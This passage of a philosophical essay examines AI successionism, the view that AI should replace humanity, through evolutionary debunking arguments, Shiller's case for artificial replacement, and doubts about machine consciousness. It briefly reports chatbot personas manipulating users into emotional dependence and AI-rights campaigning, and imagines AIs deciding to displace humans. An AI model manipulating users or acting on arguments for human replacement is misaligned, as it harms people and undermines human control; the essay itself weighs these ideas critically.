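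So the objection to a successor is partly about power. Humans could live beside beings with odd values if neither side could destroy the other. Carlsmith warns that a balance of power among AIs would not be enough, since a world of competing staple-makers and paperclip-makers might have no humans in it. Beings who care about what is good must hold some of the power.

A reader of the essay doubts that adding powerful beings with different values is always bad for those already here. If it were, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone, since every baby reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the reader does not think life would be better with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader accepts that AIs would be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

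### Descent, continuity and human nature

People who object to a successor but not to future humans need to explain the difference. The most obvious difference is descent, but over ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, descent becomes a tie to humanity in general rather than to a family. Anyone alive now who still has descendants by then will probably be an ancestor of nearly everybody, and most of those descendants will carry none of their DNA. Descent also doesn't preserve values, since children can reject those of their parents.

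Continuity may count for more. Each generation brings up the next, argues with it and usually lives to see what it does. This gives people a chance to pass on what they care about and to learn that they were wrong, which is close to Carlsmith's test for the Greeks. But even if each of a hundred small changes is acceptable to the people who make it, together they can lead to a result that the first generation would have hated. An AI that developed slowly among people and argued with them would also have some of this continuity.

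The remaining difference is human nature. Future humans will presumably still be born helpless, depend on other people and know that they will die, and an AI need not share any of this. Some evidence suggests that a common nature limits how far values drift. The oldest versions of the *Epic of Gilgamesh* are nearly four thousand years old, and readers still understand why its hero can't bear to bury his friend. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how much the modern world would horrify ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers who had time to reflect on it.

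This reply works only as long as human nature stays the same, and Hanson expects people to change it. If people removed grief from their brains, for instance, they might find Gilgamesh as puzzling as a machine would. Someone who relied on shared human nature would then have a reason to object to some of their own descendants, and less reason to object to a machine that could mourn a friend.

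## Whether values made by evolution can judge its products

People who fear a joyless or unconscious successor judge it by human values, which natural selection helped shape regardless of whether they were right. A successionist can therefore question whether that judgment is reliable. If people love humanity only because such love helped their ancestors reproduce, their love may not be evidence that humanity deserves to continue.

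This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief loses support because its cause had no connection with its truth. It is also a problem for the successionist, because the same-process argument starts from the premise that it is good that humans came to exist, which is also a human judgement. Anyone who says we can't use evolved values to judge a successor has to explain how we can use them to judge the arrival of humans.

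### When a cause counts against a belief

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. So the person is not justified in holding the belief.

Someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin fits this pattern, as does a mother who admires everything her son does and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite. But every belief has causes, and most of them give us no reason to doubt it. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease first led Marx to the subject, he could still have found good reasons for what he wrote, and a critic would have to answer them. A debunking argument succeeds only if the cause of a belief leaves no room for any influence that does track the truth.

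Such arguments work best against beliefs that rest on intuition. Most people who think pain is bad in itself can't derive this from anything more basic, so if they lose confidence in the intuition, they have no other reason to hold the belief. The belief may still be true, since an unreliable source can be right by chance.

### Street's dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applied this kind of reasoning to human values as a whole. Her target is realism, the view that some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values or would value after reflection. For a realist, cruelty would still be wrong if every thinking being approved of it. Her argument has five steps:

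1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had some relation to the independent truths about value or that it had none.
3. If it had none, most of what people believe about value is probably mistaken.
4. If it had some, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
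5. So realists have no acceptable account of how evolution and moral truth are related.

For the first step, Street points to judgements found almost everywhere, such as that parents should look after their children and that a favour deserves a favour in return. People who believed that a favour deserves an injury would have had few allies and probably few descendants. She thinks people inherit simpler tendencies rather than complete moral judgements, like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. Selection shaped these tendencies, and they influenced what people came to believe. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill their stepchildren, and women might not blame them.

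Street admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on whether the science supports her premise. Culture may have shaped our values more than she supposes. That alone would not answer her objection to moral realism, because the same question would arise about whether culture tracks moral truth.

Suppose a realist says that selection had no relation to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Here is an example with invented numbers. There are 20 independent moral questions with two possible answers each, and selection settled people's answers without regard to the truth. The chance that at least 18 are right is:

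$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.0002$$

That is about one in 5,000. Real values are connected, so the odds may be less extreme. If all 20 answers depended on a single one, such as whether suffering matters, people would have an even chance of being right about everything, but being right by chance would not be knowledge.

A realist may reply that people can correct their values by reasoning about them. They have argued about right and wrong for thousands of years and changed their minds about slavery, for example. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but she points out that people always assess some of their values by others. If selection distorted all of their values, the ones they judge by are distorted too. Reflection can make values more consistent, but it can lead towards the truth only if enough of the values people started with were sound.

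A realist can instead say that selection tracked moral truth, perhaps because ancestors who could recognise good reasons did better than those who couldn't. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks a simpler explanation is better. Parents who thought they should feed their children fed them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. An animal that notices a fire can avoid being burned, but independent moral truths can't injure it, so the realist has to explain how noticing them helped.

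The simpler explanation also covers values that many people now reject. Humans readily treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Selection could have favoured this tendency because it directed help towards relatives and people likely to return the help, but few realists would say that it spread because outsiders really matter less.

If goodness is a natural property, as some realists hold, natural selection could have favored the ability to notice it, as it favored the ability to notice cliffs. Street replies that people would have used their evolved values to decide which natural property goodness is, so the realist would still have to explain why those values led people to the right one.

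### A third factor

In their main replies, realists accept that moral truths did not cause people's moral beliefs, but propose a third factor that explains why the two agree. Similarly, two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other because the same clockmaker set them both.

David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, offers an explanation of this kind, with survival as the third factor. Suppose that survival, or something close to it that selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection also tends to make creatures think that their survival is good. Their belief will then be roughly true, even though its truth played no part in producing it. People who start with a few sound beliefs can improve the rest by reasoning.

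Enoch's assumption is far weaker than the claim that to be good is to survive, but his explanation does not settle a dispute over replacement. It would support an evolved successor's belief that its own survival is good as much as people's belief that human survival is good. It would give no such support to a successor that engineers had designed to want paperclips, because its values would not have come from selection.

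The philosopher Erik Wielenberg bases an argument on the faculties that let people think, according to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. Selection favoured faculties such as reason because they were useful. Wielenberg says it is widely agreed that, if rights exist, having certain faculties is enough to give a creature rights. The same faculties allow the creature to believe it has rights, so if rights exist, any creature capable of that belief is correct.

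On Wielenberg's view, a successor with the right faculties would have rights however it came about. Humans would keep theirs, because a person does not lose rights when someone cleverer arrives. Wielenberg also holds that moral properties can be real and important even if they arose by accident. Moral Apologetics, a Christian site critical of his view, cites the objection that having cognitive faculties doesn't adequately explain why anyone has binding moral duties. A successor might know that it had rights without recognising that humans did.

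Both replies assume a moral truth. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that having certain faculties gives a creature rights. That looks circular, since the question was whether evolved creatures are justified in trusting such assumptions. Klenk, in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, notes that some circularity seems unavoidable in defending any class of beliefs. For example, you might test whether you are good at mathematics by working out the 42nd decimal of pi, but you have to use mathematics to do it.

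Third-factor explanations like Enoch's show that realism and evolution can fit together, so Street has not refuted realism. But they are little help in deciding which of two species has the better values. Two people who compute the same decimal of pi by different methods should get the same digit, whereas humans who had evolved like lions would begin with different moral assumptions, and they could use an argument just like Enoch's to show that their own were reliable.

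### If moral truth is independent of humans

If the realists are right, a successor might understand morality better than people do. It might know more history, follow longer arguments and have no relatives to favour. People have found moral errors in what their grandparents took for granted, so they have reason to expect that a more capable mind would find errors in their own beliefs.

The successor might also do worse. If it came from natural selection, Street's problem applies to it as much as to humans, so insisting that the same process made both gives people a reason to distrust its values. If it learned from human writing, it learned from people whose values selection had shaped. Extra intelligence would help it reason consistently, but if it started from bad assumptions, consistent reasoning would lead it to bad conclusions more reliably than muddled reasoning would.

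Dan Hendrycks sets out three conditions that would all have to hold before people could count on highly intelligent AI to be moral in a way that was safe for them:

1. Moral claims are true or false, and reason can discover which.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs apply them.
3. AIs that know about morality act on it.

Hendrycks allows that all three could be true but thinks it would be folly to bet the future of humanity on them. The bet is worse than it looks, because the chances multiply. If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three would hold with a probability of 0.7³, or about 34%. (These figures are invented.)

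He illustrates the second condition with existing moral theories. A utilitarian AI that wanted as much pleasure as possible might decide that humans use too much energy and that machines could experience pleasure more efficiently. An AI that followed Kant and treated every reasoning being as an end could not kill people or lie to them, but might do little to help them. Rawls asks people to choose the rules of society without knowing what position they will have in it. Hendrycks notes that people who imagine this choice rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and AIs might leave humans out of the agreement in the same way. The third condition could fail because people do not always do what they know is right, and AIs may not either.

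A successionist does not need the second condition, which concerns whether the truth would be safe for humans. A realist has to accept that it might not be. If replacement were right, people's dislike of it would not make it wrong. But the successionist still needs a reason to believe that the successor has found the truth and will act on it.

People could ask a successor to explain its values rather than test whether it agreed with them, since a wiser being would sometimes disagree. Mathematicians can check proofs they could never have discovered, and a moral argument might likewise be easier to follow than to find. But people can find a bad argument convincing. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, led users to depend on them emotionally and to campaign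 for AI rights, but few people who heard about this concluded that the model should control the future.

In the same essay, Kulveit suggests that people should become wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over. That makes sense if there is a moral truth to find. Becoming wiser takes time, which matters to anyone who thinks the successor is coming soon, but a wiser humanity would be better able to recognise a wise successor.

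### If moral truth depends on those who judge

Street herself draws the opposite conclusion from her dilemma. She thinks truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. An antirealist like her can explain why people's values overlap so well with what selection would favour. Selection helped shape people's values, and what is good for them to do follows from those values once they have tested them against each other and the facts. On this view, broken bones are bad because creatures like humans mind having them and still think they should mind after reflection.

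If antirealists are right, there is no neutral standpoint from which to judge succession. Humans have only human values with which to judge anything, and the successor would judge by its own. It doesn't follow that the human preference for humans counts for no more than a machine's preference for machines, as some people conclude, because that comparison would itself require a neutral standpoint.

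Eliezer Yudkowsky reached a similar position from the study of possible minds. In the summer of 2008, in a series of essays that includes *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he argued that no argument would convince every mind. Consider only minds that someone could describe in a trillion bits or fewer. There could be about this many:

$$2^{10^{12}}$$

A claim that an argument convinces every possible mind is false if even one mind is unconvinced. The number of possible minds doesn't prove that no such argument exists, but a simple example supports that conclusion. Suppose someone accepts that it is raining and that the ground gets wet if it rains, yet won't conclude that the ground is wet. Adding a premise that says he should draw this conclusion wouldn't help unless he were willing to draw a conclusion from that premise. Nobody can argue him out of this, because a mind must already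 be reasoning before an argument can affect it. Yudkowsky compares the attempt to running a computer program on a rock.

If so, neither humans nor their successor can judge the successor without relying on their own values. This does not establish antirealism, since the sky is blue even if some possible minds could never be persuaded that it is. But it would be rash to assume that a sufficiently clever successor would come to share human values, even if those values were right.

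An antirealist can still say that people make moral mistakes. Street's example is a man who thinks he has a reason to treat people worse because they are outsiders. If he would give up that belief after reflection, he is mistaken now. Similarly, people who care about suffering wherever it occurs may find they have no good reason to ignore it in a machine. On Street's account, pain is a sensation that the creature feeling it takes, without reflection, as a reason to make it stop. A successor in pain would have that reason whatever humans thought. Whether humans had a reason to help would depend on their own values, which for most people include some concern for the pain of others.

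The antirealist also has to accept the uncomfortable result that a person might learn all the facts, make his values consistent, and still want humanity replaced without being mistaken. Other people could tell him that they would suffer, and they could stop him, but they couldn't point to a truth he had overlooked.

### Explaining away attachment to humanity

Some debunking arguments target a single value. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* describes attempts to debunk "partialist" moral systems, in which people have special moral duties, such as those of parents to their own children. A successionist could argue similarly against the belief that humans matter more than machines would. The argument would be that people hold this belief because selection favoured caring for one's own kind, and that they aren't justified in holding it because selection doesn't track the truth.

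The causal premise is weaker than it seems. Selection would have favored caring about one's children and group, but hardly favored caring about the whole species, most of whom our ancestors never met and some of whom they fought. Concern for humanity as such probably comes more from trade, religion and argument. The successionist might answer that people have simply extended their old feeling for the group to all humans, and now treat machines as the outsiders. That may be true of some people, but others may have been persuaded by good reasons. If so, an account limited to biological causes would be as incomplete as an account of mathematics that left out proofs.

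The larger difficulty is that the argument also applies to values other than attachment to humanity. Kahane argues that people can't use evolution to debunk one value while leaving the rest alone. If selection doesn't track moral truth, that also undermines the beliefs that pleasure is good, that intelligence is admirable, and that growing power is worth having. Successionists use those beliefs to explain why the successor would be better.

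A defender might argue that impartial concern for all minds escapes evolutionary debunking, since it is hard to see how selection could have favoured it. That may be right, but impartial concern includes concern for humans, and it cannot guide how to treat a mind without some belief about what is good for that mind. Kahane expects that if evolutionary debunking works at all, it will force people to revise their values far more radically than those who use it suppose.

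Debunking also assumes that there is an independent truth about value, which selection may not have led us to. On Street's antirealist view, a value's origin is no reason to drop it if it survives reflection, so an antirealist can agree that love of humanity evolved and still love humanity. Someone who dismisses people's attachment to humanity as "only" evolution is therefore relying on realism, and has to explain how his own values got closer to the truth than theirs.

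### Why successionism appeals to people who build AI

Critics have also used debunking arguments against successionism. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain why the view spreads, whether or not it is true. Kulveit starts from a theory that the brain constantly works to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it finds. Clashing beliefs cause discomfort, so ideas that remove the clash have an advantage over their rivals. Nobody has to design these ideas, because they can emerge and spread as people repeat and recombine existing ones.

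Kulveit lists five sources of discomfort around AI. Most people who build it have heard the arguments that it could be dangerous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad that machines could make human work and talent obsolete, and they dread a catastrophe that would leave nothing of value behind. They don't want to be remembered for standing in the way. They have also learned from the last few centuries that technology usually improves life, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that AI might end it. The belief that AI ought to replace humanity addresses all five by making the builder a hero and the loss of humanity a step towards something better.

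The view that humanity's replacement would be good draws on ideas and feelings that were already common, including disgust at human cruelty, the comparison of AI systems to children, and the thought that preferring humans is a prejudice like racism. Kulveit adds that AI systems can now spread such ideas themselves, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may win people's sympathy and so keep them talking to it.

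This explains successionism much as Street explains morality, by what a belief does for those who hold it. As a debunking argument, it is incomplete in its causal premise. Kulveit says the same discomfort leads people to think that it is better for responsible companies to build AI first, or that the risk is small. Those beliefs are more common, so the discomfort alone can't explain why a few people become successionists instead. He supports the account with quotations from prominent figures, which show that the ideas exist but not why anyone came to hold them.

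Researchers could test his claim that the pressure grows as people get closer to advanced AI, both in time and in their social circle. A survey could compare staff at AI laboratories with engineers elsewhere. But if a larger share of the laboratory staff were successionists, that might be because people who already welcomed a successor had applied for the jobs. Questioning the same people before they joined and again a few years later would be more informative.

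One reader objected that the essay explains its opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is fair, since people who expect a catastrophe can enjoy knowing an important secret and having a part in preventing the disaster. Attachment to humanity is also comforting, especially for people whose jobs and standing are at risk. As Kahane points out, both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations, and then neither side gains an advantage.

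Kulveit says he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and argues briefly against it in an appendix. He also asks for "viable pro-human ideologies" and offers some counterarguments that he considers both viable and aimed at the truth. An idea's viability is its ability to spread, so by his own account it is not evidence that the idea is right.

His explanation can still weaken one argument for successionism, that some very clever AI researchers believe it. If the view would be popular among them because it relieves discomfort, whether or not it was true, then its popularity is no better as evidence than a species' approval of itself when it would approve of itself whatever it was like. The same is true of the opposite view's popularity among people who would lose by being replaced.

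The explanation also matters more for some successionists than for others. Derek Shiller argues from the quality of lives, and critics have to answer that argument whatever led him to it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's sense of grandeur at being part of a larger scheme is closer to an intuition, and it would have less support if the feeling turned out to be a way of coping. But people who simply feel that humanity must go on are open to much the same objection.

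Someone who notices that a conclusion would be a relief has a practical reason to check it again, just as someone hoping for a tax refund should recheck a calculation that shows one. An AI researcher could ask whether replacing humanity would still seem good if another company were building the successor and had no job to offer them.

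## The argument that better lives should replace ours

Derek Shiller argues in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that if engineers could build creatures that lived much better than people do, people should let humanity die out and leave the planet's resources to those creatures. He judges successors by how good their lives would be, so his case does not depend on where they come from. He uses evolution mainly to explain why human lives are no better than they are.

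Shiller assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they could be conscious, fall in love and write novels. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Natural selection left people with aching joints, insatiable desires and a tendency to be cruel, but engineers would not need to copy any of this.

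The argument then goes as follows:

1. Human lives fall well short of the best lives possible.
2. Artificial creatures could live much better lives on fewer resources.
3. Resources are limited, so those that go to humans cannot go to artificial creatures.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
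5. So people should replace humanity with artificial creatures.

Shiller calls step 4 the Future Beneficence Principle. He does not want anyone to be killed or forced. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. Anyone who wanted natural children could still have them, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do. In a footnote, he also considers replacing all animal life, which would end the suffering of wild animals, and he finds this about as plausible as replacing humans.

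Because Shiller rules out force, his proposal avoids the common objection that replacing humanity would violate people's rights. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and are more advanced than people. The essay still supports humans fighting back, because people have rights to life, liberty and property. Shiller's artificial creatures would violate none of those rights if everyone alive had agreed to make way for them.

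### From not harming to helping

Shiller bases the Future Beneficence Principle not on a general theory of ethics but on a judgement most people share, that it would be wrong to make future generations far worse off for a small gain to ourselves, for example by wrecking the climate. Parfit's non-identity problem makes this hard to explain, because different people would be born under a different climate policy, so those who live in the damaged climate would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think the pollution is wrong. Shiller infers that the wrong must consist in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one, whoever has it. A duty not to choose the lower level then looks the same as a duty to choose the higher one.

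Someone might answer that failing to help is less bad than doing harm, but Shiller doubts that this distinction holds up. He adds that nearly every large policy makes some future lives better and others worse. If people had reasons to avoid making lives worse but none to make them better, they could hardly ever act.

That last point defeats only an extreme view. A person could count every harm double and still approve of a policy that did 100 units of good and 30 of harm. But counting harms double doesn't much help someone who wants to keep humanity, because a benefit can be enormous even when it counts half as much as a harm.

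The phrase "future generations" is more open to doubt. When people worry about the climate, they are thinking of human descendants who will exist in any case and may live well or badly. Shiller also uses the phrase for creatures that engineers might build instead of those descendants. He defends this by comparison with procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's 2001 principle that prospective parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in ordinary reproduction. Shiller argues that parents should choose an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life, and that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant.

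But Savulescu's principle is about which child to have. A couple who follow it will choose one embryo over another, but they will not ask whether their savings would produce more happiness if they stayed childless and paid for three children to be raised in a cheaper town. Shiller does consider something like that, since part of his reason for preferring artificial creatures is that they would need less. The comparison with Savulescu's principle supports choosing an artificial child who would live better, but it does not show that resources should go wherever they produce the most well-being.

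### Obstacles, repairs and pandas

Difficulty may make lives better. A woman who immediately got whatever she wanted might be happy, but she would never achieve anything. Shiller accepts this and replies that designers could give their creatures obstacles and weaknesses too, even a gambling problem or bad luck in love. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the best possible mixture of these, and parents do not teach their children to waste money to make them value being solvent later. This reply is convincing as long as the designers know which obstacles are worth having.

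People could also improve themselves instead of being replaced. Shiller expects starting afresh to be easier than fixing human bodies, which did not evolve to be easy to fix, but medicine may prove him wrong. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and space, while artificial creatures might need much less. Medical progress would not answer this second point, but relying on it makes the argument less attractive, because if humans lived as well as artificial creatures, the only reason left to replace them would be that they needed more resources.

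He last considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas do. He answers that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than people do, and that humans have been very bad for the diversity of other species. He also suggests that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. It is hard to see who this would be unfair to, since a human with a life worth living could not have been an artificial creature instead. Finally, he allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities, so his proposal is no longer strictly for replacement.

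### Ten lives or fifty

The verdict on Shiller's argument depends on how one compares populations, which a small example with invented numbers can show. One hundred units of resources can support either 10 human lives worth 6 each or 50 artificial lives worth 9 each:

$$10 \times 6 = 60 \qquad\qquad 50 \times 9 = 450$$

Ten people alive now must choose between these two next generations. If they are the last humans, each of their lives will be worth 1 unit less, because they will miss having descendants.

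| View | What makes an outcome better | Human generation | Artificial generation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | A larger sum of well-being | 60 | 450, less 10 for the people alive now | Replace |
| Average | More well-being per life in the next generation | 6 | 9 | Replace |
| Person-affecting | Being better for someone who exists anyway | No change | 10 lost by the people alive now | Keep humans |

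The total view favours replacement by a wide margin, mainly because the artificial generation has five times as many lives. Each is only one and a half times as good as a human life. Fifty artificial lives worth 2 each would total 100, which is still more than the human total of 60, though each would be much worse than a human life. Shiller would not recommend that exchange, because his conclusion applies only if the successors' lives are significantly better. Someone who accepts his conclusion because of the totals cannot reject the exchange for that reason.

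In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss "super-beneficiaries", artificial minds that could gain so much from so few resources that they would have stronger claims to them than any human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* criticizes them for not distinguishing two ways such minds could outweigh humans, by getting more out of resources as individuals and by being more numerous. The difference matters because many people would give a scarce medicine to the patient it would help most, but would not stop treating existing patients in order to create new ones.

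The average view avoids preferring large numbers of poor lives, but it has the odd implication that a single creature with a life worth 10 would be better than all fifty with lives worth 9.

On the person-affecting view, the fifty creatures who never exist lose nothing, and the ten people who do exist would be worse off if replaced, so humanity should continue. But the same view would allow people to wreck the climate, as long as those born later had lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed. Anyone who condemns this needs something more than the person-affecting view, and Shiller's argument challenges whatever they add. They might say that people should make future generations as well off as possible, whoever they are, but have no reason to make them larger. The creatures' greater numbers would then not count in their favor, but their lives would still be worth 9 each, compared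 with 6 for the humans.

Sharing might avoid the choice. As *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, a world with huge numbers of digital minds would produce far more than one without them, so the digital minds could have nearly everything and there would still be plenty for humans. If resources in the example grew tenfold, to 1,000 units, humans could keep their 100 and the rest would support 450 artificial lives:

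$$60 + 450 \times 9 = 4{,}110$$

Full replacement would bring the total to 4,500, and a strict follower of the total view would still want the extra 390. But *Super beneficiaries* lists reasons not to give such minds everything, including that people may be wrong about ethics and hold many different moral views. Someone not certain of the total view might well give up 9% of the total to avoid ending humanity by mistake.

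### A Disneyland without children

All these totals depend on the artificial creatures feeling something. Bostrom's society of unconscious modules, rich but with nobody to enjoy it, is an example of what he calls a "Disneyland without children". Shiller's argument is about how well the successors would live, and a creature without consciousness would not live well or badly from its own point of view. On most accounts of well-being, its life would add nothing to the totals. Such a society might still have some worth of another kind. G. E. Moore argued that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either.

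Let *p* be the probability that the successors are conscious. If the small cost to people alive now is left out, replacement has the higher expected total when:

$$450\,p > 60, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{60}{450} \approx 0.13$$

On expected totals, people should accept replacement unless the chance *p* that their successors are conscious falls below about 13%. On the average view, if an empty world counts as zero, 9*p* has to be greater than 6, so the successors must be at least 67% likely to be conscious.

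Nobody can say with any confidence whether the real chance is above or below these figures. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, admit that we do not know what consciousness is, what it does, whether it comes in degrees, which things have it or how to test for it. Some philosophers hold that everything is conscious, and others that nothing is, at least in the relevant sense. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness is what gives a being moral status.

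Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's paper reviews three books, including Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*. Birch would treat an AI system as a serious candidate for sentience if it had the features that certain scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information from one part of a system available to all the others. Those theories have reputable critics. Birch also gives weight to behaviour that trades risks against opportunities, as when a hermit crab puts up with stronger electric shocks to keep a better shell. But a chess program trades a bishop for a stronger position, and it probably feels nothing. Still, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think one could reasonably predict that AI systems will soon match people in conscious deliberation. An informed person could therefore put *p* at 5% or at 80%.

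Birch recommends erring on the side of caution, because people usually do more harm by ignoring feelings that exist than by imagining ones that don't. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that what counts as cautious depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. With replacement, the greater danger is probably imagining feelings that don't exist. Someone who is needlessly kind to a machine loses a little time, but if people left the world to machines that felt nothing, nobody would be left to have a good life or notice the mistake.

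Even by the total view, this is a reason to wait. If *p* is 50% and the example repeats for 1,000 generations, immediate replacement has an expected total of 1,000 × 0.5 × 450, or 225,000. If people wait four generations and have found out by then whether the machines are conscious, they can replace themselves only if the answer is yes:

$$4 \times 60 \;+\; 996 \times (0.5 \times 450 + 0.5 \times 60) = 254{,}220$$

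Waiting is the better choice even if humans get no special weight. That depends on finding the answer, which philosophers have already been seeking for much longer than four generations.

Successors could also be conscious and miserable. If *p* is 50% and there is a 40% chance that the lives of conscious successors would total −450 instead of 450, the expected total is 0.5 × (0.6 × 450 − 0.4 × 450), or 45. That is less than the 60 that humans would have had.

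### Is the theory wrong, or the intuition?

If the chance of consciousness is 20% and misery is not a risk, the expected total with replacement is 90, more than the 60 without it. The total view therefore favours replacement, even though it would probably leave a world without feeling. Most people will find this conclusion appalling. They can reject the theory, or accept it and conclude that their reaction is unreliable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong face the same choice over principles that might put insects or AI ahead of people, and they decline to make it.

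Shiller leaves his own readers free to choose. He writes that they can treat his paper as a reductio of its assumptions, meaning an argument that discredits a set of claims by showing that something unacceptable follows from them. He sees three places where a sceptic might reasonably disagree:

- Perhaps artificial minds are impossible, or nobody could ever know that they exist. Shiller finds this reasonable, but it leaves the moral question untouched, and better science might reopen it.
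- Perhaps humans have a value that nothing else could replace. The obvious candidate is being the product of undirected natural forces, which no engineer can reproduce, but he thinks it ad hoc to make so much of naturalness.
- Perhaps people owe very little to future generations. He considers this extreme.

Shiller warns that attachment to one's own kind has led people into prejudice about race and sex, and he suspects that it also influences the intuition against replacement. We can test whether that intuition is only a prejudice against machines by considering a case that involves only humans. An island supports ten families. If they all agreed to have no children, fifty happier and more frugal people from elsewhere could live there later. Few would say that the islanders ought to die out for the sake of these newcomers, so the intuition is not just a prejudice against machines. It may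 be partiality towards one's own community, which a strict impartialist would also call a bias, but most moral views leave some room for it.

The total view has stranger implications if the successors need fewer resources. If the same resources could support 5,000 artificial lives worth 9 each, the total would be 45,000, and replacement would have the higher expected total as long as the chance that the successors were conscious was above 1 in 750. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should risk everything for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. This is a good reason to reject the rule of maximising expected totals, but not to think that happy machines would have worthless lives. A person can refuse the gamble and still be glad if such machines exist one day.

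### What would have to carry over

Consciousness is necessary for Shiller's utopia but not sufficient. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that losing one ingredient of value can ruin the rest. Besides the mind that never gets bored, he describes one that enjoys the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them.

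Yudkowsky hopes for a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine. He argues that such a galaxy will come about only if somebody wants it, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will make those instead. People who say they would welcome any successor are often picturing an exotic civilisation that appeals to them because of their own values.

If only feelings mattered, a successor would not need relationships. Engineers could put each artificial creature in its own box with a permanent sense of being loved, which would probably take fewer resources than giving it real friends. Someone who thought that pleasure was the only good would have to approve. But hardly any parents would be content for their daughter to have friends who existed only in her head, however happy they made her. Most people would therefore value the fifty lives at less than 9 each if the creatures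 never met.

Variety matters for a similar reason. Fifty copies of one life worth 9 have the same total as fifty different lives worth 9 each, yet Shiller grants that something would be lost if people filled the Earth with as many identical creatures as possible, however good their lives were. So he too thinks the total doesn't include everything that matters.

Trying different things is useful to a machine because it would achieve little by repeating the same failed action, but Yudkowsky expects variety to stop being useful eventually. A machine prospecting for gold has a reason to explore until it has found the richest seam it is likely to find, and then to dig there until the gold is gone. Bored people, by contrast, want something new even if what they have is working.

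None of this refutes Shiller, because his first assumption gives designers whatever traits they want. It does show how much they would have to get right. If there were ten ingredients besides consciousness, the loss of any one would ruin the result, and the designers had a 90% chance of getting each right independently of the others, their chance of success would be:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

That alone would still leave an expected total of about 157. If the successors also had a 30% chance of being conscious, the total would fall to 47, lower than the total for humans.

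These invented figures may be too gloomy. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people expect little of a future run by AI because they are imagining a paperclip maximiser, or something equally alien. That is a fair complaint, since systems that learn from human writing are not a random selection from all possible minds. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* is much stricter, proposing as an axiom that the future has moral worth for us only if it is recognisably human. Its reason is that the further a civilisation departs from present-day humans, the less able we are to judge what would be good or bad in it. This is a reason to be slow to approve of such a civilisation, but it does not show that the civilisation would be worthless, since it could have value that we are unable to recognise.

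### Whom to care about and whom to put in charge

Another approach is to ask which AI systems people could be glad to see flourish even if those systems did not share human aims. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this question in a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* later examined. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that does what people want is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. Christiano tentatively guessed that flourishing AIs with other aims would make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align AI with human wishes. On that guess, most such AIs would fall well short of being good successors, though he thought further reflection could lower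 the figure to nothing or raise it above 90%.

Christiano distinguishes between having a life that matters morally and wanting things that are good, which are easy to confuse. A wounded tyrant deserves medical care, but that does not mean he should be returned to power. Similarly, people might owe an AI a good life without having any reason to be happy with what it chose to do.

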